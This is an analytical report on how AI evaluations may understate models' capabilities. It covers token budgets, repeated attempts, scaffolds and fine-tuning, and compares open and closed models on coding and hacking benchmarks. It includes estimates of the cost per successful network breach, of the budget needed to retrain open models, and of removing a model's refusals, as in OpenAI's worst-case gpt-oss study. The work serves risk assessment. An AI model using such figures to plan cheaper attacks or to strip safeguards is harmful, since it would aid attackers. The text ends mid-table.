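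The small gains on the coding benchmarks do not justify small budgets, because McFadyen and colleagues measured them from the top of the typical range, which for SWE-Bench Pro is already 16 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two coding benchmarks by about 25%, so a test that stopped at 1 million would miss most of that gain.

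Models also appear able to handle longer tasks when they have larger token budgets. UK AISI estimates the length of hacking task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. For the best closed models, that estimate rose from about 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours at 50 million.

### Why the curves rise smoothly

On UK AISI's hacking tasks, each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the score. This trend has no obvious end, but each additional point takes more tokens than the last.

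*Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, traces this pattern to individual tasks. A model's successful attempts at one task tend to need similar numbers of tokens. As the budget grows, its success rate on that task therefore stays low at first, climbs over a fairly narrow range and then levels off. The overall curve is smoother because tasks need different numbers of tokens, so their success rates climb at different budgets.

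Agents generally need more tokens for tasks that take people longer. AISI compared human completion times with the fewest tokens used in a successful run on 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, and millions on one that takes an hour. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, although the relationship between human time and token use is loose and may change as models become more efficient.

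*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit, puts more weight on the slowdown and argues that performance levels off beyond a certain number of tokens. Its graph plots many models, each at the number of tokens it used, so it doesn't show how one model's performance changes as its token budget grows. It also doesn't contradict UK AISI on diminishing returns, since equal gains per doubling of the budget mean that each extra token adds less.

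*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) follows the same agents from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. It rates the work they produce at each budget on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Choosing the best of ten independent samples gains exactly 400 points over a single sample, because the best of all eleven is ten times as likely to be one of the ten. Agents kept improving across the whole range, but at large budgets they gained no faster than independent sampling would. At those budgets, starting again can be a better use of tokens than continuing.

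### What happens with open-weight models

*When Agents Slow Down* provides some of the little direct evidence on open models. Four sizes of the open-weight Qwen3.5 showed the same general curve as the other agents, so the pattern isn't limited to closed models. This doesn't show that the strongest open models gain as much from long runs as the strongest closed ones.

Older open models seemed to gain little from larger token budgets. METR's flat curves for DeepSeek and Qwen models make sense because those models could only do short tasks. METR estimated a 50% time horizon of about 31 minutes for the best of them, DeepSeek's updated R1. If hour-long tasks take millions of tokens, a budget of 8 million was enough for nearly everything that model could solve. According to AISI, closed models from before November 2025 had also tended to level off early, while later ones could use budgets 10 to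 50 times larger than testers typically allowed. METR's curves are therefore a poor guide to the open models of 2026.

UK AISI's 50-million-token run of its narrow tasks is more relevant. GLM-5.2 still matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex in that run, and V4 Pro still matched Claude Opus 4.5. McFadyen and colleagues found that all three closed models were still gaining at 50 million tokens on the institute's capture-the-flag challenges. If the open models had stopped improving much earlier, they should have fallen behind, so their scores probably rose by similar amounts. However, the larger run used 96 tasks instead of 70, and models can match even if their scores differ somewhat.

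GLM-5.2 looks weaker on The Last Ones. On average it reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model UK AISI tested, so it wasn't short of budget early on. It later stalled near step 11 despite the 100-million-token limit, so more tokens in the same scaffold would probably have added little, unless the scaffold itself kept it from getting past that step.

Kimi K3's average of 17 steps includes its one complete attack, so the other nine attempts must have averaged about 15. Irregular also found that Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2 at keeping track of a long attack and recovering from failed approaches. An agent needs both abilities to make progress with a large token budget.

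Kimi K3 completed the range, but it would probably have failed all ten attempts with a 20-million-token limit. According to AISI's July 2026 summary, no model AISI had tested could complete the range with fewer than 30 million tokens.

McFadyen and colleagues found two kinds of plateau among the closed models on this range. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving because the later steps seemed too hard for it, while Claude Mythos Preview levelled off because it was already completing most of them. GLM-5.2's curve looks more like Sonnet 4.5's.

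### One long attempt or several short ones

A tester with 100 million tokens can spend them on one attempt or divide them among ten. McFadyen and colleagues used their existing runs to compare the two, counting ten short attempts as a success if any of them succeeded. At each benchmark's full budget, dividing the tokens among ten attempts raised the average score by 18.9 points on Humanity's Last Exam, 6.3 on TerminalBench, and 2.8 on both FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro.

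On the last three benchmarks, short attempts did better than one long attempt only near the top of the tested range. On SWE-Bench Pro, for example, ten attempts began to do better than one at a total of 23 to 30 million tokens, or 2 to 3 million per attempt. With fewer tokens per attempt, the agent couldn't get far enough into the task. On Humanity's Last Exam, where an answer takes no tools and few steps, short attempts began to do better at about 219,000 tokens.

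Splitting the budget would be a bad choice on The Last Ones. If no attempt succeeds with less than 30 million tokens, ten attempts of 10 million each will all fail. Jorgensen and colleagues found that the tokens needed for a given task vary little from one attempt to the next, so a new attempt rarely succeeds with a tenth of the tokens.

Newer closed models gained less from splitting the token budget across attempts, and Opus 4.6 did slightly worse with ten short attempts than with one long one on both FrontierMath and TerminalBench. Open models that trail the best closed ones may therefore gain more from restarts, but nobody has tested this on the leading open models. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling in Local Computer-Use Agents* (2026) tested small open Qwen3 models that operate a computer. It divided the work into planning and acting, and had the model generate several candidate plans.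 More candidates helped, but a single ordinary agent scored higher and used far fewer tokens.

### Running a cheap model twice

If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 40%, the chance of at least one success in two attempts is 1 − 0.6², or 64%.

That calculation is correct for one task but not for a benchmark average. Suppose a model averages 40% because it succeeds 80% of the time on half the tasks and never on the other half. A second attempt raises the easier half to 96% and leaves the harder half at zero, so the average becomes 48%. After five attempts, a model that succeeds 40% of the time on every task would reach 92%, while this one would reach only about 50%. Any variation in difficulty lowers the gain, because extra attempts help least on tasks the model nearly always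 solves or nearly always fails.

A LessWrong post, *Some (over) simplified explanation to the METR anthropic article*, used the formula to argue that Chinese open models could match the best American ones by running twice, and still cost less. The writer took the task length at which a closed model succeeded 50% or 80% of the time, then used METR's fitted curves to estimate the open model's chance of success at that length. Two attempts match a 50% success rate if the open model has at least a 29% chance on each attempt, and an 80% rate if it has at least a 55% chance. By this method, two attempts were enough in every comparison except Kimi K2 Thinking against Claude Opus 4.5 at the 50% level.

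A commenter objected that attempts were unlikely to be independent. The writer then checked METR's results task by task and found that beyond a certain task length, Kimi almost always failed, while the closed models sometimes succeeded. The writer accepted that the method was flawed.

The mistake was to treat tasks of the same length as equally difficult, when a 30% average can include many tasks that the model has almost no chance of solving. Assuming that the runs were independent was probably less of a problem, since fresh attempts at the same task with the same setup should be close to independent.

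Results from SWE-rebench, a benchmark of recent real-world coding problems, show how large the error can be. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-rebench January 2026 (test)* lists each model's average success rate on one attempt and the share of problems it solved at least once in five attempts. The middle column below applies the formula to the one-attempt average.

| Model | One attempt | Five attempts, by the formula | Five attempts, measured |
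|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 (open) | 42.1% | 93.5% | 50.0% |
| GLM-4.7 (open) | 41.3% | 93.0% | 56.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 (open) | 37.9% | 90.8% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (closed) | 43.8% | 94.4% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.2 (closed) | 51.7% | 97.4% | 58.3% |

GLM-5 gained about 8 points from four extra attempts, while the formula predicts 51. Even with five attempts, it solved slightly fewer problems than GPT-5.2 did with one. GLM-4.7, an older model, passed GPT-5.2's single-attempt score. The percentages are consistent with a set of only 48 problems, so differences of a few points between models mean little, but the gap between the predicted and measured gains is far too large to be chance.

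The February results support the argument better. AI Productivity, a website that reproduced them, lists GLM-5 at 62.8% on one attempt and 70.2% after five. With retries, GLM-5 therefore overtook Claude Opus 4.6's single-attempt score of 65.3%, but Opus 4.6 also reached 70.2% with five attempts. Retrying can thus close a small gap in a domain where the weaker model can already solve most of the same problems.

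The number of attempts can also change which open model scores best. In one monthly commentary, SWE-rebench ranked Kimi K2 Thinking first among open models with one attempt and Qwen3-Coder-Next first with five. If the concern is someone who has time to retry, a tester who reports only the single-attempt average may focus on the wrong model.

### Knowing which attempt worked

Solving a problem once in five attempts is useful only if somebody can tell which attempt succeeded. SWE-rebench uses tests to check each attempt. A programmer fixing a web form that crashes on a blank date can submit the form to see whether it still crashes, but may not notice that the repair broke something else. Someone who asks for medical advice five times has no easy way to choose among the answers.

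Attackers can often tell that an attack has worked without an expert to grade it, because they have a working command prompt on the target machine or a copy of the stolen database. It is therefore fairly realistic to tell an agent that it has captured the right flag, as UK AISI did in its cyber tests.

McFadyen and colleagues found that on Humanity's Last Exam, letting the agent submit further answers added 25.2 points when it was told whether each answer was correct and 9.3 points when it wasn't. On SWE-Bench Pro, the figures were 16.0 and 12.7. Feedback made no statistically significant difference to eventual success on the other three benchmarks.

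Software agents may need less help because they can run their code and check the result. Feedback still saved attempts on TerminalBench, where agents got 90% of the benefit of resubmission by the fifth answer with feedback and by the fourteenth without it.

Even the gains without feedback are somewhat overstated, because the scoring gave credit if any submission was correct, even if the agent later replaced it with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission, scores without feedback fell on most benchmarks, most sharply on HealthBench. They didn't fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because agents that found a correct repair tended to keep it, so an ordinary user could get much of the benefit for bug-fixing without an answer key.

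Even if an attacker can recognise success, a failed attempt can change the target for the next one. On a live network, a failure may set off an alarm, lock an account or lead the owner to repair the weakness. The Last Ones has none of these penalties. An attacker's chance of success over ten real attempts could therefore be much lower than the formula suggests, even if the first attempt has the same chance as in the test.

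An attacker developing an exploit can practise on a private copy of the software, where nobody sees the failures, and can then use one working exploit against many targets. Kimi K3's zero on ExploitBench is therefore hard to interpret. If the model had one attempt at each of the 41 flaws and a 2% chance of arbitrary code execution on each, it would still score zero 44% of the time. With ten attempts at each flaw, it would be expected to succeed on seven or eight. But if all 41 were beyond its ability, more attempts would change nothing. UK AISI and CAISI published no repeated attempts that would distinguish between these possibilities.

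### What a success costs

Price limits how many attempts somebody can make. At UK AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, an attempt at a hacking task cost around $10 on average and never more than $60. These figures are for the closed models it tested in its work with Irregular. Most evaluators could afford one such attempt, but repeating it across dozens of tasks and models is expensive.

Open models can be much cheaper to run than closed ones. UK AISI compared costs on the narrow tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, using the developers' advertised prices. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. On The Last Ones, the price of one full-length attempt with Opus would pay for nearly two with GLM-5.2 or about 70 with V4 Pro.

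Low prices don't help with a task the model can't do. V4 Pro completed fewer steps of The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker closed model from seven months earlier. If V4 Pro's chance of completing the range is close to zero, 70 attempts will mostly produce partial attacks.

Irregular proposed a better measure for hacking tasks, the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of successes. AISI found that this cost first falls and then rises as the token budget per attempt grows. It is high at small budgets because almost no attempts succeed, and it rises again at large ones because most of the extra tokens go to attempts in which the agent has already made a fatal mistake. An attacker who knows which budget gives the lowest cost per success can stop hopeless attempts and start again.

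Kimi K3's cost per success can only be estimated. At the average price per token on Vals AI's coding test, 100 million tokens would cost about $86. If every attempt used its full budget and one in ten succeeded, each completed attack on The Last Ones would cost about $860.

That price is a rough estimate. The same method gives $35 for GLM-5.3, fairly close to UK AISI's $46 for GLM-5.2. For DeepSeek V4 Pro it gives $13, which is 11 times UK AISI's figure. Long attempts may also be cheaper per token, because more of their input is re-read text.

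The success rate is even less certain. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate from about 0.3% to 45%. At $86 per attempt, the cost per success could be from about $200 to more than $30,000. Ten more attempts would cost less than $1,000 and narrow that range.

METR (2026) points out that comparing an agent's spending with a person's requires a common unit, such as dollars. A human expert would need 20 hours for The Last Ones, which would cost $2,000 at an assumed rate of $100 an hour. Kimi K3's estimated cost is lower, at $860, but given the uncertainty it isn't clear which would be cheaper.

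The figures for the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro are easier to compare but incomplete. Faisal says a successful run cost about $42 in UK AISI's December tests, and mentions three breaches in ten on a network with real-time antivirus on every machine. If $42 covers only one run, failed runs cost about the same, and three in ten runs succeed, an attacker would spend about $140 per breach.

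## What later fine-tuning adds

A larger budget or an extra attempt leaves a model's weights unchanged, but outsiders can also train an open-weight model's weights further. The developer of a closed model decides who may fine-tune it and can withdraw permission later.

Published evaluations mostly test the weights as released, and CAISI tested no copy of GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed. Removing refusals mainly changes what a model will do, but fine-tuning can also make it more skilled. Most evidence on these skill gains comes from coding. There is less evidence on hacking and biology, and much of it comes from OpenAI's study of its own open model.

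### How training changes an agent

In imitation training, the trainer collects trajectories in which an agent succeeded, often from a stronger model, then adjusts the weights to make the model being trained more likely to write the same text in the same situation. If the agent wrote the tokens a₁ to a_T, training lowers the sum of −log π(aₜ), where π(aₜ) is the model's probability for token aₜ given everything before it. For its CoderForge project, Together AI, a company that hosts and trains open models, generated 258,000 trajectories with the open model Qwen3-Coder-480B. It then trained the much smaller Qwen3-32B on the 155,000 whose code passed the tests.

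In reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at a task and an automatic check scores each one. Training makes the text of better-than-average attempts more likely and the text of the others less likely. In a simple version, attempt *i* gets the weight rᵢ − r̄, where rᵢ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and r̄ is the average of r across the attempts. If two of eight attempts pass, each pass gets +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. If all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. A model with a 1% chance of success would fail all eight attempts 92% of the time.

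A trainer can also have the model attempt many tasks and then train it on the attempts that pass. This method doesn't require a stronger model to imitate, but it works only on tasks that the model already solves sometimes.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new tasks or mainly makes its occasional successes more frequent. If training only made successes more frequent, a tester could find most of the hidden capability by giving the original model more attempts.

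### Qwen3-32B before and after

Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) documents one case unusually well, the training of an agent called DeepSWE-Preview (unrelated to Datacurve's DeepSWE benchmark). Together AI and a research team called Agentica trained Qwen3-32B by reinforcement learning alone, on 4,500 coding tasks, for six days on 64 Nvidia H100 GPUs. They left out tasks from the software projects that SWE-bench Verified uses.

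Fine-tuning raised the model's average score on SWE-bench Verified, with one attempt per task, from 23% to 42%. The team trained and tested the agent in the same simple scaffold with four tools, so the 19-point gain comes from the weights. Together AI also advertises a score of 59%, but the extra 17 points come from making 16 attempts at each task and using separate software to choose among them.

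The trajectories suggest that the model learned better working habits. It began to think through unusual inputs and to run a project's existing tests before submitting, which would help it notice if a fix to a web form broke something else. It also learned to use about 2,000 tokens to reason about the cause of a bug but only 100 to 200 for routine steps.

A scaffold can supply some of these habits without training. In Fan and colleagues' 50-task test, the original Qwen3-32B solved 48% of tasks in Agentless, slightly more than DeepSWE-Preview solved in its own scaffold. Fifty tasks are too few to rank the two setups. But retraining and a suitable scaffold may well correct many of the same faults, so adding their gains would probably overstate what the model can do.

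Later projects got higher scores from models of this size. CoderForge's version of Qwen3-32B reached 59.4% with one attempt. *SWE-Master* (2026), from Renmin University of China, reports 61.4% with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and 70.8% when the system chose among eight attempts. Qwen2.5-Coder dates from 2024, so anyone who tested it at release would have missed improvements that came more than a year later.

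### Composer and Kimi K2.5

The company behind Cursor, a coding tool since renamed Grok Build, has retrained a much larger model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, to make its March 2026 agent, Composer 2. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two stages of training. Cursor first trained the model on a large collection of text that was mostly code, then used reinforcement learning on tasks like those its users set. The reinforcement learning took place in a close copy of Cursor's own scaffold.

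Composer 2.5 uses the same base. According to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*, Cursor trained it on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. The table uses Cursor's figures to compare both agents with the original model.

| Benchmark | Kimi K2.5 in Cursor's scaffold | Kimi K2.5, as Moonshot AI reported | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
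| Terminal-Bench | 47.3% | 50.8% | 61.7% | 69.3% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1% | 73.0% | 73.7% | 79.8% |
| CursorBench | 36.0% | – | 61.3% | – (later version used) |

Cursor ran the original Kimi K2.5 in Cursor's own scaffold, so the effect of the new weights can be separated from that of the scaffold. In that scaffold, Composer 2 scored higher than Kimi K2.5 by 14.4 points on Terminal-Bench, 8.6 on SWE-bench Multilingual and 25.3 on CursorBench.

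Moonshot AI's own figures make the gain look smaller. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a bug-fixing test in several programming languages, Moonshot AI had already reported 73.0% for the original Kimi K2.5. Composer 2's extra training therefore mostly recovered performance that Kimi K2.5 had lost in Cursor's scaffold. The prompt may partly explain this, because Cursor only asked the model to solve the reported issue and gave no instructions about writing or running tests. A model that had learned to test its work unprompted would lose less from such a short prompt.

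On Terminal-Bench, by contrast, Composer 2 scored 10.9 points above Moonshot AI's own figure, and Composer 2.5 scored 18.5 points above it. Neither company's setup had reached that level with the original weights.

The largest gain came on CursorBench, whose tasks come from the working sessions of Cursor's own engineers. Those tasks are private, so the model is unlikely to have memorised them, but they closely resemble the work Cursor trained it to do. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 also did well in outside tests, ranking third on a coding-agent index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis.

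Part of the gain came from teaching the model to use its scaffold. Composer 2 summarises its own record during long tasks, and Cursor rewarded the summaries along with the finished work. Useful summaries became more common, and the model made fewer errors than with summaries written from a prompt alone. Training may therefore be able to turn losses from context summaries, like the one seen with DeepSeek V4 Pro, into gains.

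Cursor's results also bear on the dispute over reinforcement learning. During training, both the model's average score and its best score from several attempts rose. If training had only made occasional successes more frequent, the best score should have changed little. So extra attempts with the original weights probably would not have revealed the whole improvement.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

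Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers trained copies of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. Their paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025), considers an attacker with technical expertise, relevant data and a seven-figure dollar budget for GPU time. This attacker could do a lot of further training but could not build a comparable model from scratch. The researchers used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning software, which is probably better than what most attackers would have.

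The biology copy was trained to answer questions with a web browser, and its scores rose on many tests. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to removing refusals and adding the browser. On one set of long questions, the released model had scored zero because it always refused. The copy still did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that skill. In OpenAI's own biology tests, the copy scored one point higher than the company's closed o3 model on one test and lower on the others.

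The hacking copy improved much less. It trained on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, with a command line and a browser, but its score on a separate set of professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error. In OpenAI's model card, it scores three percentage points below o3 on that set. No version of gpt-oss completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues also tried imitation training and a scaffold that chose among several candidate actions, and neither added more than four points.

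The gain may have been small for several reasons. The original model never refused the hacking tests, so removing refusals could not help on them. Browsing contributed little, since the model used the browser in only about a quarter of attempts. Wallace and colleagues also point out that gpt-oss had already had extensive training as an agent before the experiment.

That last explanation can't be complete, because Moonshot AI had also built Kimi K2.5 for agent work and Composer still improved a lot. The number of training tasks may matter more. OpenAI trained its hacking copy on 264 challenges, while DeepSWE-Preview had 4,500 tasks and CoderForge drew on 51,000.

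The scoring may also have hidden some improvement. OpenAI counted a challenge as solved if at least one of 12 attempts would succeed. If training raised the model's chance of solving a challenge from 30% to 60% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 12 would rise only from 98.6% to almost 100%.

Many of the remaining failures had little to do with hacking. The model misjudged time limits, made mistakes in its tool calls and abandoned promising approaches too early. Under METR's guidelines, a tester would probably class several of these as spurious failures and try to repair them. The study is good evidence that training on a few hundred puzzles added little to gpt-oss, but much weaker evidence about what a larger training programme would add to an open model from 2026.

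Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have reached the model's maximum performance. Their training data covered only some hacking skills, their scaffolds were basic, and they did not train the model on more specialist text before reinforcement learning. Cursor found that this last step helped. When it gave a smaller Qwen model different amounts of this extra training, the versions that then predicted code better also did better in reinforcement learning. OpenAI has some evidence that training on more text alone would not bring quick gains in biology. Its o4-mini model was trained on about twice as much biology text as gpt-oss but scored about the same.

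The study's outside reviewers (METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang) made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, for example by adding a laboratory test and reporting refusals separately from other failures. It declined to rerun every evaluation with a stronger scaffold because it expected little further gain.

METR (2025) made 17 of the recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine. METR considered five of its six most urgent points resolved. On the sixth, it still objected that OpenAI had not published the scores at which it would rate a model's capability as "High", the level OpenAI treats as seriously dangerous under its safety policy.

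The review was also narrow. OpenAI accepted only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that let OpenAI approve the text. METR says the approval process did not change its conclusions. OpenAI did not ask METR to consider groups with more resources than the imagined attacker, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily and publishes the new weights.

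### What $36 can buy

In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) asked how much an attacker could improve an open model with very little money and no outside help. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in an existing scaffold for hacking competitions. With eight hours on one H100 GPU, at a cost of less than $36, they raised the agent's success rate on a set of high-school-level challenges by more than 40%. That increase is relative to a starting rate of 58%, so the final rate was at least 81%.

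With so little computing time, changing how the agent ran worked better than retraining it and accounted for most of that gain. The starting rate was also an average for single attempts, while the improved agent could try again after a failure. The test set had only 36 challenges, all fairly easy, so the percentage may not carry over to harder targets. Still, the result shows that a standard test can miss a lot of performance that almost anyone could afford to find. OpenAI's study assumed a far larger budget and found little improvement in hacking, partly because it already measured success over 12 attempts.

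### The price of retraining

DeepSWE-Preview's final training run took six days on 64 GPUs, or 9,216 GPU-hours, which would cost about $41,000 at the hourly price Wei and colleagues used. That figure excludes the team's failed attempts with other datasets and starting points, as well as the cluster of more than 1,000 processor cores it needed to run the agents' code. Even so, a small company or a university group could pay for such a project. An attacker with $1 million for GPU time could afford 24 runs of that size.

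The leading open models are much larger, and a small group might not be able to train one, but the amount of arithmetic is less of a barrier than their size suggests. Kimi K2.5 uses only 32 billion of its parameters for each token, so it needs about as much arithmetic per token as Qwen3-32B.

Memory is a bigger problem. As a rule of thumb, full training takes about 16 bytes per parameter, because the computer has to store each weight along with several numbers used to adjust it. Kimi K2.5 would need about 17 terabytes and Kimi K3 about 45. Each H100 has 80 gigabytes, so K2.5 would need at least 210 GPUs and K3 at least 560. Running them for six days at the same hourly price would cost about $135,000 for K2.5 and $363,000 for K3.

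These figures are minimums. They cover a single successful run and exclude the memory needed for intermediate calculations and for the second copy of the model that makes the practice attempts. But a group could save memory by storing numbers less precisely, as Cursor did, or by training a small set of added parameters instead of the original weights. A run that cost several times the minimum would still fit the seven-figure budget in OpenAI's study.

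Expertise may be harder to get than money. Cursor found that a faster but slightly less exact division method made training break down after about a hundred steps. It also had to make sure the training software sent each token to the same parts of the model as the software that had generated the attempt. Its main run used GPUs in three regions and a system that could manage hundreds of thousands of virtual machines.

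Composer shows that an outside company can retrain a trillion-parameter model, but not that a small group can, because the retraining may have taken a very large amount of computing. The Decoder reports that 85% of Composer 2.5's compute budget went to additional training and reinforcement learning. If that budget includes Moonshot AI's original training of the base model, Cursor used more than five times as much computing as Moonshot did.

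Outsiders can also rent some of the infrastructure. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes Moonshot AI as saying that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks' hosted training and inference platform. Such services make fine-tuning easier for ordinary businesses, but they help attackers less because the host can see who its customers are and close their accounts.

A small group may not need to train anything itself. Together AI published DeepSWE-Preview's weights, data and code, as well as CoderForge's trajectories, so anyone can build on that work without paying for it again. Composer's gains have not spread in the same way because it is available only through Cursor's products. But if a well-funded group published a retrained copy of a leading model, everyone else could download it. METR's example of the biology start-up describes this situation, which OpenAI's study did not cover.

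### Gains that fail to carry over or last

Training can improve a model on its practice tasks but help little with anything else. The copy of its model that OpenAI trained for hacking learned from high-school and university-level puzzles but made no clear progress on professional ones. Similarly, a model trained in one scaffold may do much worse in another, so a tester who runs a retrained model in a standard ReAct loop could miss much of what the training added.

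Fine-tuning often fails to improve a model. Before the DeepSWE-Preview team chose its final method, it trained Qwen3-32B to imitate Claude models and then applied reinforcement learning, but performance had not improved after 100 rounds. Training on two other collections of coding tasks also brought little progress, often because the model failed every attempt at a task and so had nothing to learn from.

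Further training can also damage what a model could already do. At one point, Composer 2 stopped using any tool except the command line, and Cursor had to adjust the rewards to correct such habits. Wei and colleagues found that longer training on a few examples made a model's answers less varied, so extra attempts became less useful. But OpenAI removed gpt-oss's refusals without lowering the model's score on graduate-level science questions. To do this, its researchers had to tune the training settings.

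Newer models often overtake a fine-tuned one quickly. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out while OpenAI was still testing gpt-oss, and both were competitive with the copy OpenAI had fine-tuned for biology, without any such fine-tuning themselves. In July 2025, DeepSWE-Preview needed 16 attempts per task to reach 59% on SWE-bench Verified. In CAISI's tests, the unmodified Kimi K2 Thinking came within three points of that score by December, and GLM-5.2 was well past it in 2026. Those newer models are far larger than DeepSWE-Preview, which has 32 billion parameters, so it may still suit someone with a single server, but a well-equipped attacker would have little reason to choose it.

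Composer 2's lead over other open models was also small on Terminal-Bench. The unmodified GLM-5 scored 59.6% in Cursor's own scaffold, 2.1 points less than Composer 2. The gap on CursorBench was 18.6 points, so specialised training helped more on the work it was designed for.

Further training can improve the newer models too, as Moonshot AI showed when it turned Kimi K3 into K3.1 Pro. UK AISI tested the two models on different networks, so its results don't show how large the improvement was. Moonshot AI has advantages that outsiders lack, including its original training data and software, but any group with enough money and skill could have started from the same K3 weights as soon as they were public.

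## Whether under-testing changes the measured gap between open and closed models

Under-testing distorts the estimated lag between open and closed models only if a better setup would raise one side's scores more than the other's. The clearest dispute about this concerns DeepSeek V4 Pro. In May 2026, CAISI judged it about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. DeepSeek reported scores for it level with those of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old.

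### Eight months or two

Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026) relays complaints from online forums. Some commenters argued that CAISI's generic ReAct agent and capped budgets understated what V4 could do in a more aggressive scaffold. Others objected to private benchmarks such as PortBench, because developers of open models can't prepare for them.

In its defence, CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks before it had the results and used the same scaffolding and weighted token budgets for every model. Choosing the tests in advance stops a tester from dropping tests a model does well on, but it doesn't guarantee that they are a fair sample of useful work.

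Closed developers can't prepare for private benchmarks either, so the complaint about these benchmarks is weak. A narrower and more reasonable complaint is that a closed developer could, in principle, see private tasks that an open developer never sees. CAISI has to send the tasks to a cloud service to test a closed model, while it ran V4 on its own servers. Nothing in CAISI's reports suggests that a closed developer did see the tasks.

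The table compares V4 with Opus 4.6 and with the scores that CAISI published for GPT-5 in December 2025.

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science questions) | 87% | 90% | 91% |
| FrontierScience | – | 74% | 72% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 92% | 97% | 92% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 92% | 96% | 94% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | – | 96% | 95% |
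| SWE-bench Verified | 63% | 74% | 79% |
| PortBench | – | 44% | 60% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | – | 32% | 46% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | – | 46% | 63% |

V4 beat GPT-5 on all four benchmarks for which both have a score, though CAISI may have changed its SWE-bench settings between the two evaluations. It also scored about as well as Opus 4.6 in science and mathematics. V4 was level with GPT-5 overall, so it must have done worse than GPT-5 on some of the other tests, most likely the last three in the table, for which the May report doesn't list GPT-5's scores.

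V4's odds of solving a task, p / (1 − p) where *p* is the success rate, were roughly half those of Opus 4.6 on PortBench, CTF-Archive-Diamond and ARC-AGI-2. A weak scaffold could explain the deficits on the first two benchmarks but not on ARC-AGI-2, for which CAISI lists no agent scaffold or token budget. A weak scaffold is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the eight-month estimate.

### From percentages to months

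CAISI's overall capability score comes from item response theory, the same method it used to fill in V4's missing hacking results. Its formula for the chance of success can be rearranged as ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ − δ, where θ is the model's ability and δ the task's difficulty. Adding a fixed amount to a model's ability therefore multiplies its odds by the same factor on every task. CAISI stretches the ability scale so that 400 points mean ten times the odds, and 200 points about three times. If a model's success rate on equally difficult tasks rises from p₁ to p₂, its score rises by

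400 × log₁₀ [ (p₂ / (1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ / (1 − p₁)) ]

If a better setup raised V4's score from 32% to 42%, its odds would rise from 0.47 to 0.72, a gain of about 75 points. A rise to 60% would add about 200 points.

Converting points to months requires a rate of progress. V4 scored 800, and GPT-5.5, released at almost the same time, scored 1260. If the best closed model eight months earlier scored about 800, closed models gained about 58 points a month. At that rate, 75 points equal 1.3 months of progress and 200 points equal 3.5 months.

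But closed models didn't improve at a steady rate. They gained about 200 points in the first six months, reaching 999 with Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and another 260 in the next two and a half months. If V4's score were higher, each of the first six months of the gap would therefore take only about 33 points to close. With 200 more points, V4 would match Opus 4.6, which was 11 weeks older, and DeepSeek's own estimate would be nearly right.

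Real benchmarks also mix easy and hard tasks, so each percentage point of difference in score reflects a larger difference in ability. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead implies that its odds of solving any given task are 14 times V4's. But across all of CTF-Archive-Diamond, where GPT-5.5 solved 71% of tasks and V4 solved 32%, its odds were only five times V4's. Some tasks are so easy or so hard for both models that a large difference in ability barely changes the result.

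CAISI's published scores allow a rough correction for under-testing. CAISI weights five domains equally (cyber, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics), which gives averages of 63% for V4, 71% for Opus 4.6 and 83% for GPT-5.5. Compared with the models' capability scores, one percentage point in these averages corresponds to about 25 capability points. Only cyber and software engineering use agents, so scoring ten percentage points higher on every agent benchmark would raise V4's average by four percentage points and its capability score by about 100 points.

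| Improvement in V4, with closed models unchanged | Points | Months at 58 points a month | Months at 33 points a month |
|---|---|---|---|
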